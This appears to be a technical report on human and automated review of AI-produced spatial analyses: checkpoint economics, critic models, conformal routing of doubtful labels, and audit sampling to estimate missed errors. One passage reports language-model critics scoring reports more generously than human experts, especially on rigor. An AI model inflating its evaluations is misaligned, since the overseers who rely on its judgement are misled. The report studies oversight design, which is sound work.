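*VALG* (2026), a system for research in machine-learning theory, assigns review by the kind of judgement needed. Human experts decide which questions are worth pursuing, and agents check the proofs once the goal and criteria are fixed. Much of a spatial analysis can also be checked against fixed criteria. Software can block a buffer on a layer whose coordinates are in degrees, compare the number of homes before and after an overlay, and flag cells without data. To catch a wrong unit, it can buffer a single test point and measure the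 area independently. A radius of 400 m gives about 0.50 km², while 400 feet gives about 0.05 km². *From Questions to Queries* (2025), on agents that query spatial databases, proposes similar rules for choosing between distances on a flat plane and on the curved Earth.

The ANASSA deployment runs such checks whenever one agent hands work to another. Software rejects sensor data without a coordinate reference system and marks gaps in a container's track instead of filling them. It also compares each spatial claim with reference data and puts the claims it cannot match on a list for the reviewer. If the reference data cover too few places, the list grows until reviewing it delays the work.

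These checks all compare the work with a rule that someone wrote beforehand. They would accept the golf course in the park layer. They would also accept a service distance far below the fire department's standard, unless someone had entered that standard.

A second model can look for problems that no written rule covers. *VisCritic-GIS* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to draw the intermediate data as maps and a critic that can read images to comment on odd results and spatial relations. The other agents then revise their reasoning and tools. The conference abstract reports better accuracy and efficiency but gives no figures. *Agentic Hazard Mapper* (2026) uses a similar model to score finished hazard maps against criteria drawn from experts and to judge whether each revision improves them.

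The critic can be wrong too. In *FRIEDA* (2025), a benchmark of map reading, misread legends accounted for about 26% of the Gemini 2.5 Pro errors that the researchers analysed, and failures to relate several maps to each other accounted for another 24%. Newer models may read maps better, but a critic that misreads a legend can still pass a bad map or send back a good one. The judge in Yu and colleagues' benchmark could compare the agent's map with the correct one, but a critic in live work has no correct map for comparison. Models may also be too generous. Three language models gave *NORA*'s reports an average of 7.73 out of 10, while six human experts gave them 6.01, and rigor was one of the two qualities on which their scores differed most. A critic is therefore best used to remove obvious faults before a person reviews the work, and its approval should not replace the person's.

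### When a checkpoint is worth its cost

A checkpoint is worth adding when

*chance of an error × share of errors that reviewers catch × loss avoided > cost of the review*

Suppose 10% of runs contain an error at some point, reviewers catch 60% of these errors, and each check costs $40. If catching an error avoids a loss of $5,000, the check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.60 × $5,000 = $300 per run, well above its cost. If the loss is only $200, the check saves $12 per run, which is less than it costs. The check breaks even when the loss per error is about $667.

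The loss avoided depends on the other checkpoints. Suppose the office already reviews the final map, and that this review catches 60% of the same errors, each of which costs $100 to correct. Without an earlier check, an error costs 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $5,000 = $2,060 on average. A new check of the plan that catches 60% of these errors, at no correction cost, saves 0.10 × 0.60 × $2,060, or about $124 per run. This still justifies spending $40 on the check, but it is much less than the $300 the check would save without the final review. If the same person reviews both the plan and the map and tends to miss the same errors in each, the plan check will save even less.

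The cost of review includes the delay it causes. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers as a bottleneck, where each minute spent on one output delays every output behind it. In this model, review is worthwhile only above a certain level of risk. That level rises as the delay becomes more costly, and falls as missed errors become more expensive or reviews more effective. An office should also count false alarms. If 90 of every 100 runs are correct, and reviewers wrongly reject 5% of those at a cost of $100 each in repeated work, false alarms add an average of $4.50 per run.

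*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a related formula to find what share of its actions an agent should take without review. The formula includes a term for errors that spread through other unreviewed actions, so some review can be worthwhile even when the harm from a single action is smaller than the cost of checking it. In the paper's example, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions when the expected harm is a third of the review cost, and almost all of them when it is 80% of the review cost. The formula assumes that review removes all of the harm, but real reviewers miss some errors.

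The catch rate is the number people guess least accurately, because the errors that reviewers miss leave no record at the checkpoint. An office can time its reviews, estimate losses from past cases, and trace a sample of runs to find the error rate, but it can't work out the catch rate from rejections alone. If reviewers correctly reject 6 of every 100 runs, the error rate could be 10% with 60% of errors caught, which leaves 4 bad runs, or 30% with 20% caught, which leaves 24.

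When designers consider what a reviewer will catch, they tend to picture an error they already know about, which makes it seem easy to spot. The same analyst may catch nearly every blank map but hardly any buffers mistakenly set in feet, so a single catch rate for a reviewer means little. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests measuring how well reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in the agent's output and counting how many they miss.

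A bad guess about the catch rate does not always matter. With a $5,000 loss, the check pays for itself even if reviewers catch only 8% of the errors. With a $1,000 loss, it prevents an expected $60 in losses per run at a catch rate of 60%, but only $30 at 30%, so the decision depends on the catch rate, which is the number the office knows least about.

### Many approvals or few

The case for approving every consequential step is that some errors are visible only at the step where they occur, and that correcting errors early saves work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested whether early correction saves time. They had 48 people supervise simulated agents in tasks of 8 to 16 steps, such as shopping and image editing. Participants checked either only at the end or also at earlier points, chosen by a model that weighed the time for each check against the expected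 time to trace and redo an error. The extra checks cut the average time for a task from 265 to 229 seconds. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred having the extra checks. The study measured time on tasks with a clear right answer, so it doesn't show how many otherwise unnoticed errors such checks would catch.

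Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, give a mathematical reason to review more often near the start. They assume that the agent drifts further from what the person wants with every step since the last review, and that each review takes longer as the work grows. For a fixed number of reviews, the gaps between them should then never shrink. If reviews do not take longer, the best spacing is nearly even. Luo and Ding tested this on web pages built in ten steps, with language models playing the agent, the reviewer and the judge:

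| Reviews after steps | Quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 6 | 7.7 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 7.6 |
| 1, 4 and 9 | 7.0 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 6.6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6.2 |
| No review | 4.4 |

Every schedule beat no review, but three reviews bunched at the start or end did worse than three spread out. The best schedule had widening gaps, but another with widening gaps, which placed reviews after steps 1, 4 and 9, scored below nearly even spacing. The test covered only ten pages, so the smaller differences may be chance. The assumption that review takes more effort as steps accumulate fits an analyst who rereads the whole chain of steps, but not one who glances at a map.

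The objection to this case is that people stop reading prompts when a system asks too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents that handle files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the actions were approved automatically, which some users chose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. Such reports don't establish how common the problem is, but they show how requiring approval at every step can leave every step unprotected. In terms of the cost rule, each added checkpoint can lower the catch rate at all the others.

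Those who favour few approvals want reviewers to concentrate on the decisions that matter most. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic model, gives an example with three steps, two of which a person can do more cheaply than AI when each step is considered separately. Letting AI run all three with one human check at the end costs 15.6 units, compared with 35.4 if the person does those two by hand. When there are fewer prompts, each can also give the reviewer more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command, while approval of a whole plan gives the user much more to judge.

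A single check at the end works only if the person can recognize a wrong result, which is hard when errors produce no warning. Requiring few approvals also leaves long stretches of work unsupervised, though people may partly make up for this by stepping in unprompted. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), data from the AI company Anthropic suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

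The objections to a single final check apply less strongly if software checks every step and a person approves the plan, the output and, separately, any action that is hard to undo. An office can add checkpoints where the cost rule supports them, most likely at the choice of data, because automated checks are poor at detecting what a layer leaves out. This arrangement is a judgement based on indirect evidence, since none of these studies compared different checkpoint placements with human reviewers doing real GIS work.

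The office can do the slow part of emergency review before the emergency. In a dry month, a GIS analyst can approve the standard plan for flood maps, including the layers, the CRS and the distances, and software can then block any run that departs from it. During the flood, someone still has to check the new satellite scene for cloud and compare the finished map with reports from the ground before the duty officer decides whether to act on it.

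## Deciding which individual results to send to an expert

One analysis can produce thousands of separate labels, such as a damage rating for every building in a city after an earthquake, when experts have time to check only a few. Approving the whole analysis at a checkpoint is then little help. Routing sends some results to an expert and accepts the rest without expert review. Most routing methods use the model's own output to decide which results are doubtful, so they depend on how well that output predicts the model's mistakes.

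### Confidence and calibration

An image-interpretation model typically gives each possible label a probability, and people call the highest of these the model's confidence. The simplest routing rule sends an expert every building that the model labels with confidence below a set threshold.

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the label is right, so that 90% of the labels with 90% confidence are correct. To check this, an office groups results that have reference labels by confidence and counts the correct ones in each group. It should do this check because raw model probabilities can be "arbitrarily overfit or otherwise untrustworthy" (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*).

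Suppose a calibrated model rates 10,000 buildings, and experts start with the least confident ratings and work upwards:

| Confidence | Buildings | Wrong labels | Share reviewed so far | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 500 | 225 | 5% | 610 |
| 70% | 1,000 | 300 | 15% | 310 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 250 | 40% | 60 |
| 99% | 6,000 | 60 | 100% | 0 |

The last two columns show that each additional review tends to remove fewer errors. The first 500 reviews remove 225 errors, while the 2,500 reviews in the third row remove only 250. Reviewing the selected 15% of buildings leaves 310 errors, compared with about 710 for a random 15%. The table assumes that experts correct every error they see. If they catch 80%, reviewing the selected 15% leaves 415 errors.

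The cost rule for checkpoints can also set the threshold for sending a label to an expert. If a review costs $40 and catches 60% of errors, a label is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1.3% for an error that costs $5,000, or 33% for one that costs $200. The threshold should therefore be lower for a hospital than for a garden shed, because mislabeling a hospital costs more.

This calculation works only if the confidence is calibrated. If the 99% group were right only 95% of the time, it would contain 300 errors, and an office that reviewed 40% of the buildings would miss five times as many errors as it expected. Correcting the probabilities would fix the estimate, but it usually leaves the buildings in the same order, so an office with time for exactly 1,500 reviews would still review the same ones. Even calibrated confidence may not help an office choose which buildings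 to review. A model that gives every label 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't show which labels are more likely to be wrong.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of possible labels, built so that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a city wants land-use labels for its parcels and chooses a rate of 90%. The basic procedure in Angelopoulos and Bates's introduction then works like this:

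1. Experts label 500 parcels, drawn at random, that the model did not see in training.
2. For each parcel, the office computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. A parcel whose correct label got 95% scores 0.05, and one whose correct label got 20% scores 0.80.
3. The office sorts the scores and takes the 451st smallest as the cut-off. The rank is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, rounded up.
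4. For each new parcel, the software keeps every label that would score at or below the cut-off.
5. Parcels with more than one possible label go to an expert.

The 501 in step 3 is the 500 old parcels plus the new one. If all of them come from the same random draw, the new parcel's score is equally likely to have any of the 501 ranks, so the chance that it ranks in the first 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%. This holds for any model, but a poor model will produce large sets, so nearly everything will go to the experts.

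With a cut-off of 0.70, for example, a label stays in the set if the model gives it at least 30%:

| Model's probabilities | Labels kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Housing 85%, shops 10%, industry 5% | Housing | Passes |
| Housing 52%, shops 41%, industry 7% | Housing, shops | Goes to an expert |
| Housing 28%, shops 26%, industry 24%, farmland 22% | None | Goes to an expert |

*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) includes a real example of the second row. The lighting in a photograph of a traffic accident made it look like a fire, and the prediction set contained both labels.

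The third row shows that step 5 should also send parcels with no possible label to an expert. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) interprets a set with two labels as an ambiguous case and an empty set as an unfamiliar one. With an accurate model, the cut-off can fall below 0.5. A label then needs more than 50% to stay in the set. Two labels cannot both have that, so every doubtful parcel gets an empty set, and an office that sent only parcels with several labels to its experts would send none. Choosing a target above the model's accuracy usually avoids this.

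### What the 90% covers

The 90% guarantee is an average over all parcels, including those sent to an expert. Accuracy may be below 90% among the parcels with a single label, which nobody checks.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues work out the difference for a model with two labels, such as "flooded" and "dry". A set with both labels always contains the right one, and an empty set never does. The error rate among single labels is therefore

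*(allowed error rate − share of empty sets) ÷ share of single labels*

With a 90% target, no empty sets and a single label for 60% of buildings, the formula gives 0.10 ÷ 0.60, so one in six of the unreviewed labels is wrong. Out of 10,000 buildings, experts would review 4,000 and about 1,000 errors would still get through. The number of errors would be the same if they reviewed 2,000 or 6,000, because without empty sets it depends only on the target. To let through only about 100 errors, the office would need a 99% target, which sends more buildings to review. With more than two labels, larger sets can also miss the right label, so the formula gives an upper limit.

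The formula needs only the counts of empty and single sets, so an office can estimate the error rate before anyone reviews a building. It can also try several targets and plot the results. The options may be limited, because on one of the researchers' datasets no target brought the share sent to review below about 60%. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) adjusts the scores to produce more single sets, which would save experts' time, but the target still allows the same overall error rate.

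The rate averages 90% over many possible expert-labelled samples, but it varies from one sample to the next, and varies more when the samples are smaller. With 1,000 parcels it typically lies between 88% and 92%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates, who consider that number sufficient for most purposes. With 500 parcels, their formula gives a range of about 87% to 93%.

A designer can instead set limits on the errors that matter for the decision. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, did this with satellite images of about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. Their model estimated household wealth on a scale from 0 to 100, and a neighbourhood counted as poor at 20 or below. When they classified every neighbourhood by the model's best estimate, they misclassified 20% of the poor neighbourhoods and 13% of the others. They then capped each kind of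 error at 5% and allowed the label "indeterminate" for neighbourhoods the method did not classify. The method classified 69% of the neighbourhoods and met both caps. About 7% of those classifications were wrong, which is more than 5% because the caps are calculated over all neighbourhoods, including the indeterminate ones.

Pettersson and colleagues simulated an aid programme in 17 countries that sent surveyors to the indeterminate neighbourhoods. Poor neighbourhoods received more aid on average than if the programme had surveyed everyone or paid everyone. The simulation assumed that a survey always reveals who is eligible, so it is a best case for expert review.

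### How an average can hide a region

Suppose a city region has 9,000 urban parcels and 1,000 rural ones. The sets contain the right label for 95% of the urban parcels (8,550) but only 45% of the rural ones (450). That makes 9,000 out of 10,000 overall, so the method meets its 90% target, even though a planning officer who handles rural applications would be relying on sets that omit the right label more than half the time.

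Gaps of this size occur in practice. In *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, Yang and Jin (2026) predicted wealth from satellite images and set the cut-off using only urban or only rural places. When they applied that cut-off to the other kind of place, as few as about 60% of the predicted ranges contained the true value. They found the same problem in satellite images with 62 land-use labels, where cut-offs from data-rich regions such as the Americas fell far short of the target coverage elsewhere.

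The simplest fix is to compute a separate cut-off for each region. The rural sets then grow until they reach 90%, and more rural parcels go to experts. But if the 500 expert-labelled parcels are representative of the region, only 50 are rural. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from the low 80s to the high 90s, so the office would do better to have experts label extra rural parcels.

The same fix helps with rare labels. If 2% of buildings have collapsed, a method can miss every one of them and still meet a 90% target. Setting a separate cut-off for each label prevents this, provided the sample contains enough collapsed buildings. With a 90% target, the sample needs at least nine to produce a usable cut-off for that label.

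Sometimes nobody knows which group a new place belongs to. Yang and Jin compute a set of labels for each known region and keep any label that appears in at least one set. A naive version produces very large sets, so they also train a score to make them smaller. In their tests the method reached about 90% even in the worst region. However, its protection covers only regions, or mixtures of regions, that were in the expert-labelled data.

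### Why neighbouring places cause trouble

Nearby places tend to resemble each other, which geographers call Tobler's first law. Houses on one street often have the same builder and the same roof, so a model that mislabels one will probably mislabel its neighbours. If the 500 parcels come from five streets, they provide far less information than 500 scattered parcels would, and a reviewer may learn little from them about the other side of the city.

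Sen and Saha (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening*, explain that the guarantee still holds when places resemble each other if the expert-labelled places and the new places are random draws from the same area, though the cut-off varies more from sample to sample. The method needs exchangeability, which means that swapping a new place with an expert-labelled one would not change the probabilities. Clustered samples and distant targets can violate this condition. Such violations are likely to be common because experts often label places that are easy to reach.

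The cut-off comes out too low when the expert-labelled parcels lie next to the training parcels but the new ones do not, because the model does unusually well on the labelled parcels. When Sen and Saha simulated this situation, all four methods they tested fell short of 90%, with results between 85% and 88%. Closeness to the training data also inflates ordinary accuracy figures. Magyari-Sáska (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Geographical Research*, points out that neighbouring image tiles can be almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the training images into the test set. The review praises a study of crop burning in Thailand for testing its model on separate areas.

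*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026) explains that weather data are not exchangeable because of seasons, trends and the similarity of successive days. One fix it describes is to adjust the allowed error rate as outcomes arrive. This could work for flood alerts, where the outcome is known within days, but would not work for land-use labels that nobody revisits.

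A common fix for spatial data is to give more weight to expert-labelled places near the new one. Luo and Lou (2026), in *The Cartographer as Auditor*, describe a version called GeoConformal prediction and propose mapping the uncertainty at each location so that an analyst can inspect it. Weighting works only where there are labelled places nearby. In one of Sen and Saha's simulations, all the labelled places lay in a distant patch, and a quarter of the predicted ranges were infinitely wide. For a parcel, the equivalent is a set containing every label, which at least sends the parcel to an expert.

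*Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) tested a related repair on the 62 land-use labels. Its label sets contained the correct label 88.6% of the time overall, against a target of 90%, and less often in Asia and Europe. But the median set had about seven labels, so a rule that refers every set with more than one label would send at least half of the images to experts, which may be more than the office can handle.

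Sen and Saha's own method removes the part of each error that can be predicted from nearby errors and compares what is left. They tested it on 723 air-quality monitors across the United States. When they held out random monitors, the predicted ranges contained the true reading about 90% of the time. When they held out whole states, the figure was only 87% to 88% for their method and two earlier spatial methods. Some states again did worse than the average. Among 19 states with enough monitors for a closer look, the figure was just 74% in the six that a warning measure had marked as riskiest. The measure had predicted 77% for those six, so it identified the problem well, but it needed readings from inside each state. An office entering a new region therefore needs at least a few local reference labels to know whether its routing works there. Pettersson and colleagues similarly recommend a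 small, recent survey in each region where a programme operates.

### Flagging unfamiliar places

An office can check whether a new place resembles the training data before it has any local labels. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) use the term "area of applicability" for the places that do. Their method puts the model's input variables, such as rainfall and temperature, on a common scale and gives more weight to those that matter most to the model. It then calculates a dissimilarity index for each new place by taking the distance, in these weighted variables, to the most similar training place and dividing it by the average distance between training places. In their example, a distance of 2.46 and an average of 2.29 give an index of 1.07.

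A place is outside the area if its index exceeds a limit derived from the training data. The 2020 preprint set this limit at the 95th percentile of the training places' index values. The published version uses the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, according to *waywiser* (2023), a paper on software for assessing spatial models. An office comparing two maps should check that both use the same rule. A single odd training place can make a whole unfamiliar district look covered by the training data, so *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) also describes counting the training places that are similar enough to each new place.

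Meyer and Pebesma tested the idea on a simulated map of Europe, where they knew the true value everywhere. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on data from 50 places. Cross-validation, which tests a model on training places held back in turn, gave an estimated typical error of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it, in places such as parts of the Alps and the west coast of Norway. The dissimilarity index followed the pattern of errors fairly closely (a correlation of 0.71). Disagreement among the trees, which analysts often treat as a sign of uncertainty, did not match the pattern, and the trees can all agree on a wrong prediction in unfamiliar places.

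The match would be weaker on real data, because the simulated values depended only on climate variables. A model can also do well in an unfamiliar place. The flag means that nobody knows how well the model does there, which is a good reason to send the result to someone who knows the place, even when the model's confidence is high. For models that work directly on images, an office would have to measure distance in the neural network's internal features, because single pixel values carry little information about what an image shows.

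### Learning to defer and active learning

The methods so far use only information about the model, but sending a case to an expert helps only if the expert does better. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on roofs under thin cloud, and an expert looking at the same image is right 62% of the time. On flat roofs after a hailstorm, the model is right 80% of the time and the expert 99%. Routing by confidence sends the cloudy roofs first and gains two correct labels per hundred reviews, while sending the flat roofs would gain nineteen.

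Learning to defer trains a system to choose which cases to send to an expert. Each training example includes the image, the reference label and an expert's answer. Training minimises the combined errors of the model and the expert, plus a penalty for each referral, so the system learns to refer the cases where the expert reduces errors most. Some cases are better handled entirely by the AI or entirely by a person.

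The method needs a lot of data. Experts have to judge many cases, including ones the model would get right, and the reference labels must come from a better source than those same experts, such as field visits. A router trained on one analyst's answers may work poorly for another. Like the model, it can fail in an unfamiliar region because it has no examples from there. A small office will probably do better with a confidence threshold and a separate flag for unfamiliar places.

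Active learning also sends selected cases to experts, but to improve the model rather than to protect the decision. If the model is uncertain about 200 similar roofs, labelling ten of them may improve it almost as much as labelling them all. An office that has to pay claims on those roofs still needs someone to look at all 200. Active learning may also select a parcel in a district where nobody plans to decide anything. Meyer and Pebesma suggest using their index to choose places for new field samples, so one map of unfamiliar places can help both to improve the model and to protect decisions, but each purpose needs its own list of cases to check.

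Neither kind of selected case should go into the sample that sets a conformal cut-off. Both kinds include too many hard cases, so a sample containing them would no longer resemble the parcels the model has yet to label.

### The confident error

A serious weakness of all these methods is that they don't send an expert the errors a model makes with high confidence. A building whose ground floor has collapsed can look intact from above, and a model may label it undamaged with 99% confidence. The conformal set then contains only that label. The image resembles thousands of intact roofs in the training data, so the building also lies well inside the area of applicability. As a result, no expert reviews the building, and rescuers pass it by.

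The golf course in the park layer is a similar case, but the reference labels may be wrong too. If the experts made them from satellite images alone, they may also have called golf courses parks. The calibration check would then show excellent results despite the error, and the conformal guarantee would still hold, because it covers only agreement with the reference labels, not whether the site is a park.

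Experts also can't learn about errors in the results that passed by reviewing the routed cases, whether they correct a third of those cases or almost none. An office can catch some of the errors the model was confident about with rules that ignore its confidence, such as sending an expert every hospital and school, or every building where a report from the ground contradicts the label. Random audits of the results that passed can find errors that these rules miss.

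## Estimating the remaining errors from an expert-checked sample

Checkpoints and routing can remove errors, but an office that uses them still doesn't know how many are left. It can estimate the error rate of all its outputs by having experts check a random selection of them, called an audit sample. The sample has to include results where the AI found nothing, because those results include every case it missed.

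### Checking what the AI passed over

Suppose an image-interpretation model labels 10,000 of a region's 100,000 buildings as damaged after a flood. If experts checked only those 10,000, they could correct every false alarm but would learn nothing about the other 90,000, and a family whose damaged house the model missed would still get no help.

The office therefore draws two random samples, 200 of the flagged buildings and 200 of the unflagged ones. Experts find that 160 of the flagged buildings and 6 of the unflagged ones in the samples are damaged. The 3% rate in the unflagged sample suggests that about 2,700 of the 90,000 unflagged buildings are damaged. Reviewing only flagged buildings would not have revealed these errors.

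A sample counts as random here only if every building had a chance of selection above zero and the office knows that chance. *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2014), a widely used guide to checking maps, treats this as its most important rule. A sample of only the buildings that are easy to reach doesn't qualify, nor does a sample of only the doubtful cases routed to experts. The office can use the chances of selection to calculate how many buildings each checked one represents, which is 50 in the flagged group and 450 in the unflagged group.

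### From the sample to an estimate

The stratified method in Olofsson and colleagues' guide weights each group by its size. If *W* is a group's share of all buildings, *n* the number checked in it and *p* the share of those that are damaged, then

*share damaged = sum over the groups of W × p*

*standard error = square root of the sum over the groups of W² × p × (1 − p) ÷ (n − 1)*

In the example, the estimated share of buildings damaged is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.107, or 10,700 buildings. The standard error is √(0.1² × 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 199 + 0.9² × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 199) = 0.0112, or about 1,120 buildings. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2,200 buildings, each way.

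| | Damaged | Undamaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Unflagged | 2,700 | 87,300 | 90,000 |
| Total | 10,700 | 89,300 | 100,000 |

The table gives three measures of accuracy:

- Overall accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, (8,000 + 87,300) ÷ 100,000, or 95.3%.
- User's accuracy, which computer scientists call precision, is the share of flagged buildings that are damaged, or 80%.
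- Producer's accuracy, or recall, is the share of damaged buildings that the AI flagged, 8,000 ÷ 10,700, or about 75%.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model finds rare damage, since a model that flagged nothing would score 89.3%. Recall matters most to a rescue team, but the estimate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way because it depends heavily on the six damaged buildings in the unflagged sample. Small counts have a similar effect in Olofsson and colleagues' worked example, which uses an invented map of forest change. Only 3 of the 490 sample points mapped as unchanged are deforested, but they account for a quarter of the estimated deforestation.

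Pooling the two samples overstates the AI's recall, because each damaged building that the AI missed represents nine times as many buildings as one it flagged. The experts found 166 damaged buildings, of which the AI had flagged 160. Pooling them gives a recall of 96%, which is much higher than the true figure.

Counting the AI's labels is also unreliable. Here the count of 10,000 is close to the estimate of 10,700 only because the 2,000 false alarms offset most of the 2,700 misses. In total, 4,700 addresses have the wrong label. Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025) advise estimating areas from the experts' sample instead of counting pixels on the map. Their *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* is the current protocol of the international Committee on Earth Observation Satellites.

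### How many buildings to check, and in which group

With 400 checks in total, the split between the groups changes the margins:

| Flagged checked | Unflagged checked | Margin on the number damaged | Margin on user's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | ±3,060 | ±4.5 points |
| 200 | 200 | ±2,200 | ±5.6 points |
| 100 | 300 | ±1,910 | ±7.9 points |
| 80 | 320 | ±1,900 | ±8.8 points |
| 40 | 360 | ±2,020 | ±12.6 points |

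Moving 100 checks from the flagged to the unflagged group narrows the margin of error on the number of damaged buildings by about 300, because most of the uncertainty comes from the much larger unflagged group. The best split for this estimate is about 80 flagged and 320 unflagged buildings, based on Neyman allocation, which sets each group's sample size in proportion to *W* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)). But with fewer flagged buildings checked, the office knows less about how many flags are false alarms. *Impact of sample size allocation when using stratified random sampling* (2012) describes the same trade-off for maps of change, where a large sample of the mapped changes helps to measure user's accuracy but not necessarily the area of change.

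To find the total number of checks for a target standard error, the office can use a formula from Tyukavina and colleagues' protocol:

*n = (sum over the groups of W × √(p(1 − p)))² ÷ (target standard error)²*

With the best split of checks across the AI's labels, a margin of ±1,000 buildings takes about 1,440 checks. A simple random sample that ignored the labels would need about 3,670, so even an imperfect map saves experts a lot of work. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks. The size of the region hardly affects the margin in percentage points, so 400 checks give almost the same margin for ten million buildings as for 100,000.

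The office has to guess *p* to use the formula, even though *p* is what it wants to find out. Tyukavina and colleagues suggest first checking about 50 units in each group, then calculating how many more to check. They also recommend reserving at least 30% of a mapping project's budget for assessing accuracy.

Experts can find more misses with the same effort if the office knows where misses are likely. Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged buildings stand next to flagged ones and 20% of them are damaged, compared with under 1% of the other 80,000. Treating the 10,000 as a third group cuts the margin of error for 400 checks from ±1,900 to about ±1,500. The protocol's worked example on forest loss in Nepal uses a similar group, a strip one pixel wide around the mapped changes. In the example's pilot sample, more than half of the estimated forest loss was outside the area mapped as loss.

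### When experts find no errors

If none of the 200 unflagged buildings had been damaged, the formula would give that group a standard error of zero, as if the AI had certainly missed nothing. When a random sample of *n* contains no errors, the rule of three gives a more realistic upper limit on the error rate of about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. The rule works because, with an error rate *e*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *e*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 3 ÷ *n*.

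For the 200 unflagged buildings, the limit is 1.5%, or 1,350 missed buildings. To show that the AI had missed fewer than 100, experts would have to check about 2,700 unflagged buildings and find no damage in any of them. The rule also applies to a GIS agent's runs. If an office traces 60 of its 2,000 permit analyses and finds no errors, up to 5%, or 100 permits, could still be wrong. Tyukavina and colleagues use a different method that gives somewhat lower limits, such as 2.3% instead of 3% for a sample of 100.

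The Nepal example shows how a sample with no errors can mislead the planning of further checks. The pilot found no forest loss among 100 points in the interior of stable forest, so the formula allocated no points there. Without the pilot points, that interior would have had no chance of being sampled. The protocol therefore recommends entering a small made-up rate of loss instead of zero.

### Clustered errors and unreachable places

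Similarity between neighbouring buildings doesn't bias the estimate if the office draws its buildings one by one from the whole region. Experts may check whole streets to save travel time, but they then learn less from the same number of checks. Olofsson and colleagues cite a European land-cover study in which a block 10 km wide gave no more information than 25 scattered points.

A standard approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of buildings checked per street and *r*, usually between 0 and 1, measures how alike buildings on the same street are. If the 200 unflagged buildings come from ten streets of 20 and *r* is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The sample then gives about the same precision as 69 scattered buildings, and the margin of error on the number damaged grows from ±2,200 to about ±3,700.

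A regional sample is also too small to estimate how much damage the AI missed in a single district. A district with 5,000 unflagged buildings would receive only about 11 of the 200 checks. Even if none of those 11 buildings were damaged, the AI could have missed damage in up to about a quarter of the district's unflagged buildings. An officer choosing which districts to help first needs a larger sample from each one.

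Experts may also be unable to reach some of the selected buildings. If they can't reach 20 of the 200 unflagged buildings and find six damaged among the rest, between 6 and 26 of the 200 are damaged. The total number of damaged buildings left unflagged could then be from 2,700 to 11,700, before counting sampling error. Replacing the 20 with buildings on dry streets would hide this problem, since a flooded road is a likely reason experts couldn't get through. Olofsson and colleagues advise reporting how much of the sample experts could not check.

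### Correcting many AI labels with a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference starts from the AI's labels for every building and uses a small expert sample to correct them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average:

*estimate = average AI label over all buildings + average of (expert label − AI label) over the sample*

Suppose experts check a simple random sample of 1,000 of the 100,000 buildings. Each label is 1 for damaged or 0 for undamaged, and the AI's labels average 0.100 over all buildings. In the sample, experts find 20 false alarms and 27 misses, so the correction is (27 − 20) ÷ 1,000 = 0.007. Adding this to the AI's average gives an estimate of 0.107 again, or 10,700 damaged buildings.

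The corrected estimate's margin of error depends on how much the AI's errors vary, rather than how much the damage varies. Here the margin is about ±1,340 buildings, compared with ±1,920 from the experts' labels alone. Without the AI, experts would have to check about 2,000 buildings to get the same margin. The correction works for any model as long as the sample is random and the model did not train on it, but a poor model may not reduce the number of buildings experts have to check. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s under the name "difference estimator".

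Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on the share of Amazon forest lost between 2000 and 2015. They had 1,596 parcels with reference labels, largely from field visits, and predictions based on satellite images. In each of 100 trials, they kept the labels of some parcels and hid the rest. The AI's predictions alone gave a narrow interval that missed the true share. Prediction-powered intervals stayed valid and were narrower than those from the labels alone. The method needed 21 labels to conclude that deforestation had occurred, compared with 35 without the predictions. Measuring the share precisely is harder and would take many more labels.

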